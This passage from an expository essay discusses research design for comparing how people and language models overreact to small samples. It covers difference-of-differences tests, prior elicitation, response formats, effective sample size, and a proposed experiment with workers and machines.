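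Suppose five results justify moving an estimate 20% of the way from the group average to the observed rate. The invented figures below show how far each kind of judge moves it.

| Judges | Machine's results | Worker's results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Models | 40% | 56% | 16 points |
| Difference | 20 points | 26 points | 6 points |

A fair test needs both people and models to judge both workers and machines. Testing only workers can show that models overreact more than people (56% against 30%), and testing only models can show that they overreact more to workers than to machines (56% against 40%). Only a study with all four combinations can show that the gap between models and people is 6 points larger for workers (26 points) than for machines (20 points), which statisticians call a difference of differences. Without the machines, the whole 26-point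 gap might look like a special weakness in judging people.

The answer can also depend on the scale. In the table, replacing the machine with a worker multiplies people's movement by 1.5 but models' by 1.4, so by that measure people are more affected. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the data.

In *The human-authorship halo*, a study of literary taste, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested both people and models with correct and swapped authorship labels. The 556 people and 13 models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions and chose the better match for a given style. People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. For models, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%. Swapping the labels therefore shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and models' by 34.3, a difference of 20.6 points.

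A label can't change how well a passage matches a style, so any shift the label caused was a bias. But whether five results come from a worker or a machine can matter a great deal, so a shift in that case isn't necessarily a bias.

### The same results from a worker and a machine

Suppose a worker and a machine each succeed in 2 of 5 tries, and both workers and machines average 70%. That average is worth 20 observations for workers but only 5 for machines, because the machines differ more from one another. The correct estimates are:

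worker: (20 × 0.70 + 2) / 25 = 64%

machine: (5 × 0.70 + 2) / 10 = 55%

A judge who gives these answers has changed the estimate by 6 points for the worker and 15 for the machine, and neither change is an error. A judge who says 60% for both has overreacted to the worker and underreacted to the machine, though giving the same answer may look fair.

The weights could easily be reversed, since machines from one production line may be almost identical. If the experimenter says nothing about this, judges will rely on their own assumptions, and people seem to make different assumptions about people and machines. Across 13 studies, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023) found that people generalise an AI system's failures more broadly than a person's. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI agent's abilities to be more uniform than another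 person's, even after seeing evidence against this.

Models also fill in missing details. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads that a product costs $8 instead of $5 and assumes competitors' prices have risen too. Replacing "worker" with "machine" could similarly change what a model assumes about training, wear or the difficulty of the task.

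### Setting the prior or asking for it

The simplest remedy is to tell judges the average and how much individuals vary around it, preferably in numbers rather than words. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model converted descriptions of someone's beliefs about a coin into beta distributions. It gave a belief held "quite" confidently the weight of 10 observations and a "very certain" one the weight of 20. Another judge might convert the same words differently. An experimenter could instead show the long-run success rates of 50 past workers, and use the same list for machines.

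The other remedy mentioned earlier is to ask for an estimate before showing any results, but the prior a model gives when asked isn't always the one it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) compared the priors GPT-3.5 gave with those implied by its predictions and found that they differed.

Another approach is to infer the prior from behaviour. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists had used with people. The judge sees some results and gives an estimate, the experimenter generates new results from that estimate, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the estimates depend on the judge's prior rather than the first results. But the method assumes that the judge follows Bayes' rule. A judge who overreacts will follow each new batch of results too closely, so the estimates will spread out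 and the prior will look weaker than it is.

The prior and the later estimate should also come from the same conversation. Filbry asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film reaching different review scores. When the questions were in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule tested. When they were in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of cases. But stating a prior may make a judge reluctant to move away from it, so half of the judges should give only the later estimate.

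### Starting points and the choice of evidence

A judge's starting estimate limits how far the estimate can move. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, show how this can distort a common way of scoring forecasts. A model forecasts an event four times, first with no information and then with three increasingly detailed briefings. The score is the slope of a straight line through the four forecasts. If a₀ to a₃ are the probabilities given to what actually happened, the slope is:

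(−1.5a₀ − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 1.5a₃) / 5

For forecasts that never fall, the steepest possible slope is 0.4 × (1 − a₀), which occurs when the second forecast equals the first and the last two are 100%. A model that starts at 50% can therefore score up to 0.20, while one that starts at 90% can score at most 0.04, however well it uses the briefings.

Jenkins and Cardei recommend accounting for the starting forecast and dividing the slope by its largest possible value. This helps measure how well a model uses evidence, but it would be the wrong correction for a test of overreaction, because a judge who jumped to 100% after one success would get a perfect score. A better test compares how far each judge's estimate moves with how far it should move from that judge's own starting point. For example, with the same prior weight, 2 successes in 5 should lower an estimate of 90% more than an estimate of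 70%.

The way evidence is chosen can also bias a test. When the model that wrote the briefings had information about the outcome, the average forecast rose from 52% to 69%. Without that information, the average rose only to 57%. The model may have selected evidence that pointed to the outcome, or its briefings may have been weaker when it lacked the information. An experimenter who picks a worker's first five results after seeing the rest of the record could also favor results that match it, so those five should be picked at random.

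### The form of the question

Small changes in how researchers ask for an estimate can change the errors they find. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems that required combining a base rate with new evidence. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and the correct ones.

| Request | Average error |
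|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 points |
| Work through the arithmetic, then give an estimate | 0.76 points |
| Several candidate estimates | 7.75 points |
| Several candidate estimates, each with a weight | 10.51 points |

The extra error in the last row came from asking for the weights, not from using them. When Jhang took a simple average of the same candidates instead of a weighted one, the error changed by only about 0.05 points. Asking for an answer from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100 also increased the error, by about 7 points, when the problem used percentages.

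People and models should answer the same question on the same scale. If people used a slider and models wrote five candidates, a difference between them might come from the response format rather than from overreaction. Giving some of the people and some of the models a second format would show whether the result depends on the first.

Researchers should also test the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Filbry did this with a task in which models had to identify which of eight invented proteins they were studying. The models received the base rates and the probability of every experimental result. By the end, each model that answered without reasoning gave the right protein at least 30 points less probability than a program that followed Bayes' rule did. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the program.

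Human participants also vary in the time and tools they have. A model that writes out its counts is more like a person with a pen, a calculator and plenty of time than like the online participants who spent about ten seconds on each forecast. A fair test could therefore ask some people to answer quickly and others to use a calculator and show their working.

### How many participants a model counts as

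Asking one model the same question 100 times doesn't produce 100 participants. In *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), Lin explains that the answers may be independent draws from the same model, but they are not independent in the way different people's answers are. Lin compares treating them as separate participants to counting one person who reads 40 sentences as 40 people.

The loss of information can be large. Suppose researchers run each of 10 models 100 times, and half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between models. For conclusions about models in general, the effective number of participants is:

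1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20

Learning much more about models in general requires testing more models, preferably from different developers. Running the same models more times, even a million times each, would not be enough. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to draw conclusions only about those models, and says that some of the usual statistical methods need about 20 models.

A test also needs many different problems. In Jenkins and Cardei's main experiment, differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in the final forecasts' errors, and differences between the seven models accounted for only 0.5%. With only one story about a worker and one about a machine, researchers could easily mistake a difference between the stories for an effect of the label.

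### Keeping famous experiments out

A model may recognise a test and reproduce the result described in its training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the instructions didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group. When the instructions named it, the model conformed 83% of the time with lines and 39% of the time with invented strings of symbols. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case. Someone who tested gpt-oss-120B only with the named version might conclude that it was very susceptible to social pressure.

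The instructions in a test of overreaction shouldn't mention the law of small numbers or base-rate neglect, and the problems should use new stories and randomly generated results. But Bose found that an arbitrary number almost completely determined gpt-oss-120B's estimates of invented quantities, while it had no influence on the model's estimates of familiar facts. Relying on that number may be reasonable when a model has no other information about the quantity, so the problems should clearly state an average and spread for invented workers and machines.

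Recognition may be less of a problem in less famous experiments. *CogGym* (2026), which gives people and models the same published experiments, asked models to name the source paper from the materials alone. Commercial models gave the exact title 3.3% of the time and open models 0.1%, and recognition didn't seem to affect how closely their answers matched people's. But a model can reproduce a puzzle's answer from its training data without being able to name the paper the puzzle came from.

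### What similar averages hide

Letting models stand in for the human participants as well would be much cheaper but risky, even if their average answers had matched people's before, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Suppose people overshoot the correct estimate by 4 points for both workers and machines, while models overshoot by 6 points for workers and 2 for machines. Both average 4 points, but changing the label from machine to worker raises only the models' overshoot, by 4 points. The test is meant to measure this effect of the label.

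Models can also exaggerate differences that are small or absent in people. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Several other studies found that models' answers varied less than people's. An average can also hide two very different kinds of answer, as Qwen3-235B's did with the coin tosses.

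Researchers can correct for some of these errors by having people and models answer some of the same questions and measuring how their answers differ. The gains in precision have been modest so far. In one study, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave estimates no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would give alone. A study of how people and models differ would still need real people in both human conditions.

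A second group of people would also be useful for measuring how much of a model's mismatch with the first group comes from ordinary variation between groups. For *CogGym*, 521 people repeated 15 of the experiments. Their average answers matched the original ones more closely (an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did (0.62).

### A workable design

A practical test could begin by showing each judge a list of long-run success rates, labelled as those of either past workers or past machines. There would be two lists, one that should carry as much weight as 20 observations and another that should carry as much as 5. Each list would appear under both labels, so that neither label always went with the larger correct change in the estimate. Each person would see only one label, which makes the purpose harder to guess. Each model would see both, in separate conversations.

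Everyone would then see 1, 3, 10 or 100 results from a newcomer. Nisbett and colleagues' island experiment also varied the sample size and the kind of thing people judged, but its questions had no correct answers. Here, the correct estimate moves this far from the average toward the newcomer's observed rate:

| Results shown | List worth 20 observations | List worth 5 observations |
|---|---|---|
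| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 3 | 13% | 38% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 83% | 95% |

A judge who gave the answers in the last column for both lists would be right about one list but would treat each result in the other as if it were four. The range of sample sizes also helps distinguish this error from sample-size neglect, because a judge who always went halfway would overreact to 1 and 3 results but underreact to 100 with either list.

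Testing how judges respond to a single result requires precise estimates. If an average of 70% counts as much as 20 observations, one success justifies an estimate of 71.4% and one failure justifies 66.7%. A judge who rounds to the nearest 5% can't express either, so it would be better to ask how many of the next 1,000 tries will succeed.

For each sample size, researchers would vary the number of successes and measure the slope, meaning how much the estimates rise with the observed rate. Random errors in the answers don't bias this slope, although they do bias the regression of forecast errors on revisions. They could then compare each judge's slope with the correct one and calculate the difference of differences from the four cells.

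These problems have exact answers, but a judge might do well on them and badly with real people. A second part of the test could use real records, such as students' answers and machines' test results, with their true labels. Judges would see the first few results, and researchers would compare the judges' estimates with the success rate over the rest of the record. The records should be nameless and more recent than the models' training data, so that the models can't draw on memorized results.

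Researchers can test whether estimates are reasonable by measuring, across several hundred records, how strongly early results predict later ones. One newcomer's later results aren't enough, because the newcomer may have been lucky. For the 18 baseball players described earlier, the right estimate was about a fifth as far from the group average as the player's early record. A judge whose estimates for similar players were consistently twice that far from the average would be overreacting, whatever their prior.
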